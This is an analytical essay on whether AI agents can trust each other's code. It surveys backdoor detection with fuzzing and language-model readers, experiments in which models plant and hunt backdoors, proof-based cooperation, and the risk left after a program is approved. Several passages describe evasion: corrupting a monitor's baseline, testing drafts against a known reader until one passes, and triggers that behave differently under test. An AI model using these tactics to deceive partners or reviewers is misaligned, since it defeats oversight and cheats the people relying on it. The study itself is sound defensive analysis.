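LILY detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on backdoored changes and 83% of runs on backdoored releases. A low false alarm rate matters at least as much here as a high detection rate. If one change in 1,000 contained a backdoor, LILY would raise about two false alarms for each backdoor it caught, while a tool that flagged all new behaviour would raise at least 100.

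LILY also shows where the problem is. For the backdoored release of vsFTPd, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven, which were enough to reveal the backdoor. A person or a language model could judge seven lines far more reliably than a whole release.

Rerunning LILY wouldn't remove most of the remaining false alarms on releases. Of the 43 that occurred in 1,000 runs, 40 came from two updates of the same sound library, and LILY flagged both every time. An honest author whose program is wrongly flagged could therefore be unable to clear it by running the tool again.

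### How far these results carry

The detection rates are based on only 13 backdoors in 13 programs. The researchers made 50 backdoored releases by planting the same backdoors in different releases, so the test cases are much less varied than 50 separate backdoors would be. Three of the 13 copied real attacks, and the researchers say that LILY could have prevented all three. In their reproductions, it caught the vsFTPd backdoor in all 20 runs, the PHP backdoor in 16 and the ProFTPD backdoor in 14, so a project that ran it only once could have missed either of the last two. The researchers also created the benchmark, and every backdoor in it causes system calls that differ from normal behaviour, which their tools are designed to detect.

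If LILY misses a backdoor, the backdoor becomes part of the version that the next change is compared with. Later checks of single changes won't flag it because it is no longer new. Comparing releases can give another chance to catch it if the older release is clean.

Detection also depends on the fuzzer reaching the backdoor's trigger. On average, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the changed lines it could in principle have tested, mainly because projects had not set up their tests to exercise all the code. Detection was worst with old and incomplete test set-ups. In releases of three of the programs, LILY found the backdoor in only about 40% of runs. Kokkonis and colleagues report that the fuzzer usually reaches nearly all of the changed code when set-ups are up to date, but a dishonest author may supply the tests along with the program.

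Even good tests can't reach some triggers. The researchers left the XZ Utils backdoor out of their benchmark because it responds only to someone who holds a secret cryptographic key. A fuzzer can't guess the key step by step, and trying every possible key would take far too long. GPT-5 could still flag the compiled code, because a reader doesn't have to activate a function to see that it doesn't belong. Reading code and running it therefore miss different things, so using both should catch more than either alone.

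Kokkonis and colleagues also studied how attackers might evade LILY, and concluded that most approaches would take considerable effort and might expose the attacker. Corrupting the tool's record of normal behaviour was the most damaging approach they measured, cutting detection to 54% for single changes and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored detection to its usual level, but raised false alarms to about 2.5% for single changes and 18% for releases. They can't rule out a backdoor that never produces an unusual combination of system calls, though they think one would be hard to make.

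Evading this kind of monitoring would be much easier for an agent that only wants to cheat its partner. The backdoors in these tests break into computers, which requires making unusual requests to the operating system. A program that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma only has to output a different move. The dishonest seller's program, which keeps a buyer's deposit because it misreads the time, records a forfeited deposit in the same way whether or not the buyer was really late, so the program's requests to the operating system don't reveal the betrayal.

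A tester who knows what counts as betrayal can look for it directly, for example by checking the moves a program makes or the deposits it returns. SPARC's labels came from running programs in this way, though against a single opponent. The tester would still have to reach the situation in which the program defects, and strangers who meet for one deal usually have no earlier, trusted version to compare it with. Their testing would be more like ROSA's than LILY's, taking hours and producing several suspicious results for someone to judge.

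## When the author of a backdoor is more capable than the reader

Most of the tests so far varied the reader and kept the bad programs fixed. But when two AI agents inspect each other's programs, the one that wrote a program may be much more capable than the one reading it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this by having 14 language models both write backdoors and look for them. This was part of their broader work on how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one.

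### The Backdoor Code game

The game starts with 225 correct Python solutions to competition-level programming problems. One language model, the author, alters a solution so that it fails on some rare input. The change counts as a working backdoor if the program still passes its original tests, which the author can't see, and its output differs from the original's on an input the author names. The author gets up to five tries at each program. If all five fail, the reader wins by default.

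If a backdoor does work, the researchers remove the comments and show the program to the reader, which judges five times whether it contains a backdoor. They take the majority verdict. This reduces chance variation but doesn't help a reader that is usually wrong. If the judgements were independent, a reader that spots a given backdoor 60% of the time would catch it by majority vote 68% of the time, while one that spots it 40% of the time would catch it only 32% of the time.

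The researchers tested every pairing of author and reader and turned the results into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. Each model got one rating as an author, *H*, and another as a reader, *G*. The reader's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400))

If the author's rating is 200 points above the reader's, the reader wins about 24% of the games, since 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)) is about 0.24. If the gap is 400 points, the reader wins one game in 11.

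Engels and colleagues measured each model's general capability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The scores ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o. They expected skill at any game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line as general capability increases, and level off once nobody could play better.

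In Backdoor Code, ratings in both roles rose with general capability, but they rose steeply for authors and barely for readers. Readers still had the advantage overall, and even the strongest authors didn't win significantly more than half their games against the weakest readers. In a blog post also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers point out that if these trends continue, a future model could be better at writing backdoors than at finding them. Other kinds of oversight may behave differently. When models judged debates, greater capability helped the judges but made almost no difference for the debaters.

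### What the 10% estimate assumes

Engels and colleagues then extended the fitted lines to an author with 400 more points of general capability than the reader, and estimated that oversight in Backdoor Code would succeed 10% of the time. This is close to the one game in 11 above only by coincidence, because these 400 points measure general capability, which the fitted lines convert into ratings for the game.

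The 10% also includes any benefit from a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The researchers used the number of steps that worked best. An agent reading a stranger's program has no such chain, so the same calculation can't give it better odds than 10%.

The largest gap between any two models in the experiment was 274 points, and at that gap the reader still won about half the time or more. The estimate for a 400-point gap therefore depends on the author's line continuing to rise steeply beyond the data, and the paper's results give a reason to doubt that it would.

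Stronger authors won more games because more of their backdoors worked at all. Once a backdoor worked, a given reader was no more likely to miss it if a more capable model had written it. The author's results depend on both steps:

author's win rate = share of programs with a working backdoor × share of working backdoors that the reader misses

If an author produces a working backdoor for 60% of programs and the reader misses half of them, the author wins 30% of the games. A more capable author that always produced a working backdoor would win 50%, and could win more only if its backdoors were also harder to notice. For the reader's success to fall to 10%, it would have to miss at least 90% of the working backdoors. A very poor reader might miss that many, but the experiment provides no evidence that a stronger author would cause a reader to do so.

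The reader's rating also reflects the author's failures, which count as wins for the reader, so it is not a detection rate. In the example, the reader wins 70% of the games but catches only half the backdoors it sees.

Every program the readers judged had a backdoor, so a reader that flagged everything would have won every game. This makes the reader's nearly flat line hard to interpret, because a weak model that flags too much could get the same rating as a strong one that flags only what it understands. If the game had included programs without backdoors and penalised readers for rejecting them, the stronger readers might have earned clearly higher ratings than the weaker ones.

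In some ways, the game made detection easier than it would be in practice. Each program was a single short file, and Engels and colleagues say that most of the successful backdoors would typically be obvious to a human reviewer. The backdoor writers never learned how a reader had responded, and their programs had to pass thorough hidden tests, which a stranger's program might not face.

The experiments took place in early 2025, and all 14 models are far less capable than those of late 2026. The best recent evidence about strong readers comes from a different task, finding accidental flaws.

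### What current models find in ordinary software

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the developers of 680 projects, more than half of them without an outside check first.

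The 94.2% is the share of checked alarms that were correct, not a detection rate or a false alarm rate. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) found false alarm rates between 10% and 50% when six leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, read source code. They argue for specialised security models instead, but the best of these still had a false alarm rate of 9.7%.

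Checking can remove many false alarms before anyone acts on them. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Some models can do part of this checking themselves. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's independent review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model's skill at building attacks helps it confirm that a suspected vulnerability is real.

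Missed flaws are harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the accidental flaws in a large program. The best models had already more or less solved every public benchmark Epoch AI could find for detecting vulnerabilities in source code. But comparing several readers of the same code gives a rough idea of how much each one misses.

Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo, a security vendor, had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one of the models, 20 by two, and one by all three.

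Suppose each model independently had the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The ratio of flaws found by two models to flaws found by one would then be

3*p*²(1 − *p*) / 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p* / (1 − *p*) = 20 / 100

which gives *p* ≈ 17%. The same assumption predicts about one flaw found by all three, as Echo observed. The real rate would be lower if some flaws are much easier to find than others, and higher if the models specialise in different kinds. Still, a low overlap like this makes it unlikely that any of the three found most of the flaws.

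Results from Firefox also suggest that models miss many vulnerabilities. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in version 148. If nearly all of the 271 were already in version 148, Opus had found less than a tenth of the known total. However, Epoch AI warns that the recent surge in discoveries may partly reflect higher spending, since Anthropic's programme offered its partners up to $100 million in credits.

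Mythos Preview did much worse on curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that has been audited unusually thoroughly. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Epoch AI infers that those scanners had found everything Mythos Preview would have found. Alternatively, the remaining flaws may be too hard for any of these models to find.

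### Whether this skill carries over to deliberate flaws

Some of the skill used to find accidental bugs should also help find deliberate ones. Several winning entries in the Underhanded C Contest hid their bad behaviour in memory errors, and a reader that can trace an accidental memory error through a program can often trace a deliberate one. Mythos Preview also found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, so a model may catch a flaw that many human readers have missed.

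But a model can often confirm a memory error by making the program crash, and most of the flaws on Anthropic's public list are memory errors. The seller's program that wrongly keeps a buyer's deposit doesn't crash, so a reader can confirm the cheating only if the agreement between buyer and seller is clear enough to check the program against. The list even includes two flaws in dnsmasq. Claude Opus 4.6 had explained away a backdoor planted in that program in BinaryAudit, although that test withheld the source code.

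A bigger difference is that a dishonest author can choose a flaw the reader is likely to miss. If 17% were the true rate in Echo's test, an author who picked a flaw of that kind at random would get it past a given model five times in six, without trying to hide it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that deliberate sabotage is also hard to catch in research work.

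### How far more computation helps the reader

A reader can make up for some lack of ability by working longer. It needs to find only one decisive flaw to refuse a program, so the author has to hide every sign of the backdoor. In a related argument about AI and computer security, quoted by Willison (2026), Drew Breunig says that if a model keeps finding weaknesses for as long as someone pays for the search, defenders can protect a system by outspending attackers on that search.

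How much the reader gains from reading a program several times depends on how it combines the results. Suppose each reading is independent, and a model flags a program containing a certain backdoor in 40% of readings and an honest program in 10%.

| Rule for rejecting a program | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single reading flags it | 40% | 10% |
| At least three of five readings flag it | 32% | 1% |
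| At least one of five readings flags it | 92% | 41% |

The last rule catches nearly every backdoor but rejects two in five honest partners. Readings by the same model are also not fully independent. If the model misunderstands a program the same way each time, five readings are little better than one. Using different models should help more, and the low overlap in Echo's test suggests that they miss different things.

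The reader can avoid most of the extra false alarms by rejecting a program only after confirming a flaw. But honest programs have flaws too, as Anthropic's thousands of reports show. If the reader rejected every program with a real flaw, it would reject most large ones, so it also has to decide whether a flaw would let the other side cheat.

### When the author can test against the same reader

Computation also helps an author who knows which model will read the program, because the author can test drafts on that model before submitting one. If the reader catches 95% of first drafts, an author who writes 100 different versions can expect about five to pass, and can submit one of those. The 95% detection rate then gives almost no protection, unless the reader's verdict changes from one reading to the next.

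Backdoor Code found that stronger models didn't write subtler backdoors, but the models couldn't revise their backdoors, and the finding may not hold when they can. In experiments by Mitropoulos and colleagues and by Wu and Nita-Rotaru, attackers who could revise false descriptions and comments did much better. Revising the code itself is harder because each version has to keep working, but better models would make that easier.

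A reader can keep its choice of model secret, or pick one at random from several after the author has submitted the program. The author then has to get the backdoor past all of them. This works best if the reader has access to models that the author can't test on, and worst if only the author has access to the stronger model. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so such differences in access already occur.

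A newer model can be much more capable than an older one. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run of a simulated attack on a well-defended computer network, where they had to find their own way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Attacking a network differs from hiding a flaw in a program, but an agent that reads code with last year's model could be similarly outmatched by an author using a newer one.

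The size of the program probably matters as much as the capability gap between the models. In a program of a few dozen lines, a capable reader can work through every branch, so past a certain point extra capability no longer helps the author hide a backdoor. Engels and colleagues expect this levelling-off in any game simple enough to play perfectly. In a program with hundreds of thousands of lines, extra capability still helps the author, so an author who can choose the length has a reason to make it long.

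## Whether cooperation between agents can rest on reading code

A program that can see another program's code can compare it with its own, look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, run the other program and copy its move, or ask a language model to assess the code. Hidden defection gets past some of these methods far more easily than others, and the safest methods are hard to use.

### Comparing the texts

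The exact-copy program is safe from hidden defection, and it only has to compare two files character by character, without understanding either.

The method works in other games too. Tennenholtz proved that players can use it to stabilise any combination of payoffs their strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The shared program contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program.

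Some of these stable outcomes are unequal. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the game theorist describes one in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the standard payoffs, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first has no reason to switch programs, because the second player's program would defect against any other program, and the first would then get at most 1.

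Matching code exactly is inflexible because, as Oesterheld points out, even one extra space breaks the match. A program's author can list other acceptable programs, but someone has to choose them in advance. The method therefore suits agents that can agree on a text beforehand, perhaps a standard program that many people have had time to examine.

### Proving that the other program cooperates

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

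Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. They seem bound to get stuck, since each has to prove something about a search that depends on its own. When Critch and colleagues put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% wrongly guessed that the programs would defect.

According to Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. The statement "both FairBots cooperate" meets this condition, because the system can prove from the programs' code that if the statement had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate. A proof of cooperation therefore exists, and both programs find it if they search long enough.

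Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as its proof system never proves anything false. Reassuring names and comments in the opponent's code don't affect FairBot's decision, because the proof is about what the code does.

FairBot's safety also depends on its defecting when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues examined the opposite rule, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. If a program following this rule searches only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that openly always defects, because no proof of that defection is so short. With long searches, two programs that follow the rule defect against each other, again because of Löb's theorem, even though the rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. Ordinary code review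 resembles this rule, because a reviewer who approves any code without a visible problem can be wrong by not looking hard enough.

FairBots are much more flexible than exact copies because they can cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages. But an honest programmer benefits from them only if the cooperation is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues note that FairBots do not reward "spaghetti code", which is too tangled for the search to analyse efficiently.

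Searching for proofs is also slow. A program that tries every possible text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that two programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they happened to try the right proof first, and they conjecture that better search methods would let an ordinary computer run the two programs against each other. A programmer could also send a proof along with the program, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Glass, however, considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program that an opponent wrote.

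A more demanding version, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This stops it from cooperating with programs that cooperate with everyone. This second proof needs stronger logical assumptions, and Filan notes that program authors must then coordinate on which proof systems to use. Each added check also makes it harder for others to prove things about a program.

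### Running the other program

Instead of proving how its opponent will behave, a program can run the opponent's code and copy its move. Two programs that always did this would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability, ε, without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move.

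When two of these programs meet, every nested run has another chance to end the chain. The average number of runs is

(1 − ε) / ε

which is 99 if ε is 1%. A smaller ε means fewer blind moves but more computing.

An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the program cooperates blindly and 1 when it doesn't. Its average payoff is

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

With ε at 1%, an opponent that always defects averages 1.04, far below the 3 it could get by cooperating. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) gives two-thirds as the highest ε that works when the temptation payoff is 4. With a temptation payoff of 5, the limit falls to one-third, because above that an opponent could gain by defecting some of the time.

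However innocent its code looks, an underhanded program misbehaves in a trial run just as it would in the real game, provided that both give it the same inputs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies games in which programs receive only each other's code and some random numbers, and can't tell whether they are in a simulation.

Programs outside such games receive much more information. Contest entrants hid triggers that depended on the computer's clock or its number of processors. A program could use the same method to cooperate on the reader's machine and defect on its owner's. The dishonest seller's program would also pass any trial in which both clocks were set to the same time zone.

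A single trial is also weak evidence of how a program will act if it chooses at random. If the opponent defects in one game out of ten, the trial will usually show cooperation. Over many games, the simulating program defects about as often as its opponent does, so neither gains much on the other, but that doesn't help someone making one large deal.

With three or more players, each run must start at least two others, and the runs multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by passing the same random numbers to all the simulated programs so that they stop together. By default, these programs still finish with probability 1, but their average running time is infinite when ε is small.

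Programmers don't all have to choose the same method for their programs to cooperate. Oesterheld proved that four different programs cooperate with one another: the simulating program, FairBot, a suitably adjusted PrudentBot, and a program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. None of the four cooperates with the exact-copy program.

### Asking a language model

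Using a language model is the most flexible way to check a program's code, but also the easiest to fool, because a model can read programs in any style and produce a verdict even when it can't prove it.

Glass distinguishes strategies that respond only to an opponent's behaviour from those that also respond to features of its text that don't affect behaviour, such as labels and style. Proving what the opponent will do, or running its code faithfully, depends only on behaviour, so a false comment can't change the result. A language model reads the comment along with the code. The exact-copy program also responds to comments, but a dishonest author can't exploit this because the program defects if the opponent's text differs at all from its own.

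In an early tournament, many entries relied on searching their opponents' code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

The best language model that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested misjudged about one strategy in eight, even though none of them contained deliberately hidden behavior. FairBot also rejects some honest programs, but it does so because it lacks a proof, while a language model may reject one because it misunderstands the code.

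Filan and Oesterheld both see the proof-based programs partly as a simplified model of agents that have good but uncertain beliefs about each other. Filan wasn't sure that anything like Löb's theorem would still hold for such agents. Critch and colleagues show that cooperation can survive some randomness. If each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with a probability of at least 95%, and cooperates 95% of the time if it finds one, both cooperate in at least 90% of games. But their programs still rely on proofs that are always correct, and a language model's judgments can be wrong.

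### Why no reader can judge every program

Computer scientists sometimes object that reading code can't work at all because of Rice's theorem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation that if a question about what programs do has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no method can answer it correctly for every program. Whether a program will ever defect is one such question.

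No checker can correctly predict for every program whether it will cooperate. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, making the prediction wrong.

The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* uses Rice's theorem to question whether one AI agent could work out how another makes decisions by reading its source code. Lin and colleagues mention the theorem as one obstacle to formally verifying programs, and use language models as approximate interpreters instead. The theorem still applies, because a language model is also a program. The model gives an answer where a proof search might not, but the answer may be wrong.

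Replies to the forum post point out that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but not proofs about particular programs. For example, a program whose only instruction is to return 0 will clearly finish. Before accepting a program, languages such as Coq and Idris can automatically check that it will finish. Tennenholtz's programs always finish because they are written in a language without loops.

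An agent choosing a partner can also refuse any program it can't verify. FairBot does this by defecting whenever it finds no proof of cooperation. Cooper and colleagues do something similar when they need to know whether a program's output depends on certain private random numbers. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for this, so they check whether the program reads the numbers. The check wrongly rejects programs that read the numbers and then ignore them, but no program that uses them can pass.

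A reader can therefore detect every defecting program despite Rice's theorem, but only by also refusing some honest ones. In practice, it may refuse very few if honest programmers know its rules and keep their programs simple.

A time limit also helps. If every program has to answer within a second, a reader can find out what a program does with any given input by running it for a second. The difficulty is then the number of possible inputs, which also makes triggers hard to find by testing.

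### Programs that only look simple

Underhanded code is a problem for a policy of refusing only confusing programs, because it looks simple. Many of the winning contest entries were under 100 lines and easy to follow. A person or language model using this policy would have accepted them, since the contestants wanted readers to feel that they understood the code.

Requiring a proof is stricter than reading the code. Linus Åkesson's program for inspecting warheads gave the same name to two different number types in separate files. A reader might not notice, but an accurate proof would have to account for the difference, so it couldn't show that the program compares the scans correctly. FairBot's approach would therefore reject the program even if nobody found the trick.

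John Meacham's program for blacking out a rectangle in an image is harder to deal with. If a customer asks for a proof that every point in the rectangle ends up black, the program passes, because every point is black. But it leaks information through the number of zeros it writes for each point, which the customer didn't ask about.

The dishonest seller could do the same. A valid proof might establish that the program returns the deposit whenever the recorded collection time is earlier than the deadline. But if the proof treats both times as plain numbers, it won't show that they come from clocks in different time zones, so the program could still keep the deposit when the collection was on time.

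Cheating is mostly easy to define in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, since there are only two moves and everyone knows which one is the betrayal. In a more realistic deal, someone has to describe in advance everything that would count as cheating. Agents could make this easier by accepting only programs in a small language with few permitted actions, but they would have to give up any deal the language couldn't express.

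### How risky an approved program is

An agent that relies on a language model won't have a proof, so it needs to know how much risk remains after the model approves a program. Let *p* be the share of programs that defect, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The chance that an approved program defects is

q = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 20% of programs defect, and that an agent reading their code detects 90% of the defectors and wrongly flags 5% of the honest programs. Out of 1,000 programs, it approves 20 of the 200 defectors and 760 of the 800 honest programs. About 2.6% of the 780 approved programs therefore defect, compared with 20% if the agent approved every program without reading the code.

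Here the detection rate matters more than the false alarm rate. If the reader detected only 50% of defectors, the risk would rise to 11.6%. If it detected 90% but flagged 40% of honest programs, the risk would be 4%, but the reader would turn away 320 honest partners.

Whether a risk of 2.6% is acceptable depends on the payoffs. If an agent declines to cooperate with an approved program, it gets 1, the same as for mutual defection. Cooperating yields 3 if the partner is honest and 0 if it cheats, so on average it beats declining as long as the risk of being cheated is below two-thirds. If being cheated yielded −100 instead of 0, the risk would have to be below 2/103, or about 1.9%, and the same reader would no longer be reliable enough.

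### When hiding defection stops paying

The share of defectors can change, since authors can decide whether to cheat based on the payoff. Suppose an agent defects against every program its reader flags. An author who hides defection then gets the punishment payoff, P, if the reader flags the program, and the temptation payoff, T, if it approves the program.

An honest author gets the reward, R, if the reader approves the program. If the reader wrongly flags it, assume that the deal falls through and the author gets P. Hiding defection pays less than honesty if

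dP + (1 − d)T < (1 − f)R + fP

which is the same as

d > [T − R + f(R − P)] / (T − P)

With the standard payoffs and no false alarms, the detection rate has to be above 2/4, or 50%, for honesty to have a higher average payoff than hidden defection. A false alarm rate of 5% raises this threshold to 52.5%, because the reader sometimes punishes honest programs, which slightly lowers their average payoff.

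A larger temptation has a much greater effect. If T were 100 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the reader would have to detect more than about 98% (97/99) of hidden defections to deter cheating. At a 90% detection rate, a cheat would average 10.9, more than three times what an honest author could get. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real market, but a reader that deters cheating in small deals could easily fail to do so in a large one.

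Agents could try to make up for this by fining authors whose programs get flagged. With a temptation of 100, a fine of 100 and no false alarms, the required detection rate falls from 98% to 49%. But the reader would also fine some honest authors. With a false alarm rate of 5%, an honest author would average

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (1 − 100) = −2.1

and would do better to stay away. Sparing authors who made honest mistakes wouldn't solve the problem, because underhanded code is meant to pass for an honest mistake.

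### Why measured rates don't fit the formulas

In the formulas, *d* is the detection rate for programs the agent will actually meet. Dishonest authors will choose whichever tactic the reader is worst at detecting, so *d* can't simply be taken from one of the published tests.

Suppose a reader catches one tactic 99% of the time, another 95% and a third 60%. A test that used all three equally would report a detection rate of about 85%. If the temptation payoff were 10, deterrence would require about 78%, so the reader would appear good enough. But authors who knew its weakness would all use the third tactic, and they would gain more by cheating than by cooperating.

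Claude Opus 4.6 found 94% of the flaws in Thornton's short programs with deceptive comments, but only 49% of the backdoors in BinaryAudit's compiled programs. If 20% of programs were defectors and the false alarm rate were 5%, about 1.6% of the programs it accepted would defect at the first detection rate and 11.8% at the second. An agent using this model could protect itself by refusing compiled programs. More generally, dishonest authors have worse options whenever an agent can rule out in advance a kind of code that its model checks poorly.

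The tests also differ in what they count as success, and most didn't measure false alarms.

| Case | Who hid what | Best detection rate | False alarm rate | Could the author adapt to the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underhanded C Contest | Programmers hid deliberate misbehaviour in short programs | Not measured | Not measured | No feedback before judging |
| Human review (Braz and colleagues) | Researchers planted ordinary flaws without disguising them | 81% for a well-known flaw, after a warning | Not measured | No |
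| SPARC | Nobody hid anything | 88% accuracy, not a detection rate | Not reported | No |
| SEVRA-BENCH | AI systems misdescribed changes that restored old flaws | 98% of the harder cases | Not reported | No |
| Revised descriptions (Mitropoulos and colleagues) | An AI system misdescribed changes that restored old flaws | 6% (1 of 17) | Not measured in this test | Yes, up to three revisions of the description |
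| Deceptive comments (Thornton) | A researcher added false comments to flawed programs | 94% | Not measured | No |
| Notices to AI reviewers (Cloudflare) | Researchers added reassuring notices to malicious scripts | 90% for the best model | Not measured | No |
| BinaryAudit | Experts planted backdoors in compiled programs | 49% found and located | 17% for one of the two best models | No |
| Backdoor Code | AI systems planted backdoors in short programs | No separate rate reported | Not measured | Could retry until the backdoor worked, but got no feedback from the reader |

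The table can't be used to rank the readers, because the same reader could get very different scores under different scoring rules. For example, Thornton accepted any answer with a suitable keyword, while BinaryAudit required the right location in the program.

The lowest detection rate, 6%, comes from the only test in which the author could respond to the reader's objections. That test was small and mostly used an older model, so 6% isn't a good estimate for current readers. But the much higher rates come from tests in which the author couldn't respond, and an agent with a lot to gain from cheating would probably try to answer objections.

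### Programs that call neural networks

The code determines what the programs discussed so far do, but an agent's program might instead give a neural network a description of the situation and take whatever action the network outputs. A reader could understand every line of that program and still not know whether it will cooperate, because the decision depends on the network's weights, the numbers set during training.

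Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could model interactions in which people submit prompts for language models to carry out. Such a prompt is even easier to read than ordinary code, but the reader learns only what its author requested. A model asked to cooperate may do something else.

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, so FairBot would refuse to cooperate with most such programs. A reader that can run the network can still do a trial run, but this covers only the situations the reader tries.

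Comparing texts works well even for neural networks, because a computer can compare two files of weights as easily as two pieces of code. Two agents that use the same model with the same prompt could recognise each other and cooperate. However, a match shows only that the two programs are identical, which gives little assurance to an agent that doesn't understand its own network. If the other side trained the model that both agents use, it may know of a trigger that works on both copies.

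Examining a model's weights may not reveal a hidden trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for some learning methods, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that others cannot feasibly detect even with full access to the model and its training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The reader may not have the weights of the neural network that a program uses. If the program queries a network on its owner's computer, the owner can replace that network after the reader has approved the code, which has the same effect as running a different program from the one the reader checked.

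An honest author can reduce these problems by limiting what the network controls. The seller's agent might use a neural network to negotiate the price, while a few lines of ordinary code return the deposit regardless of what the network recommends. The buyer's agent then has to verify only those lines. This works for promises that an author can write as fixed rules. If the network also decides whether the buyer returned the goods in good condition, the buyer still has to trust the network.
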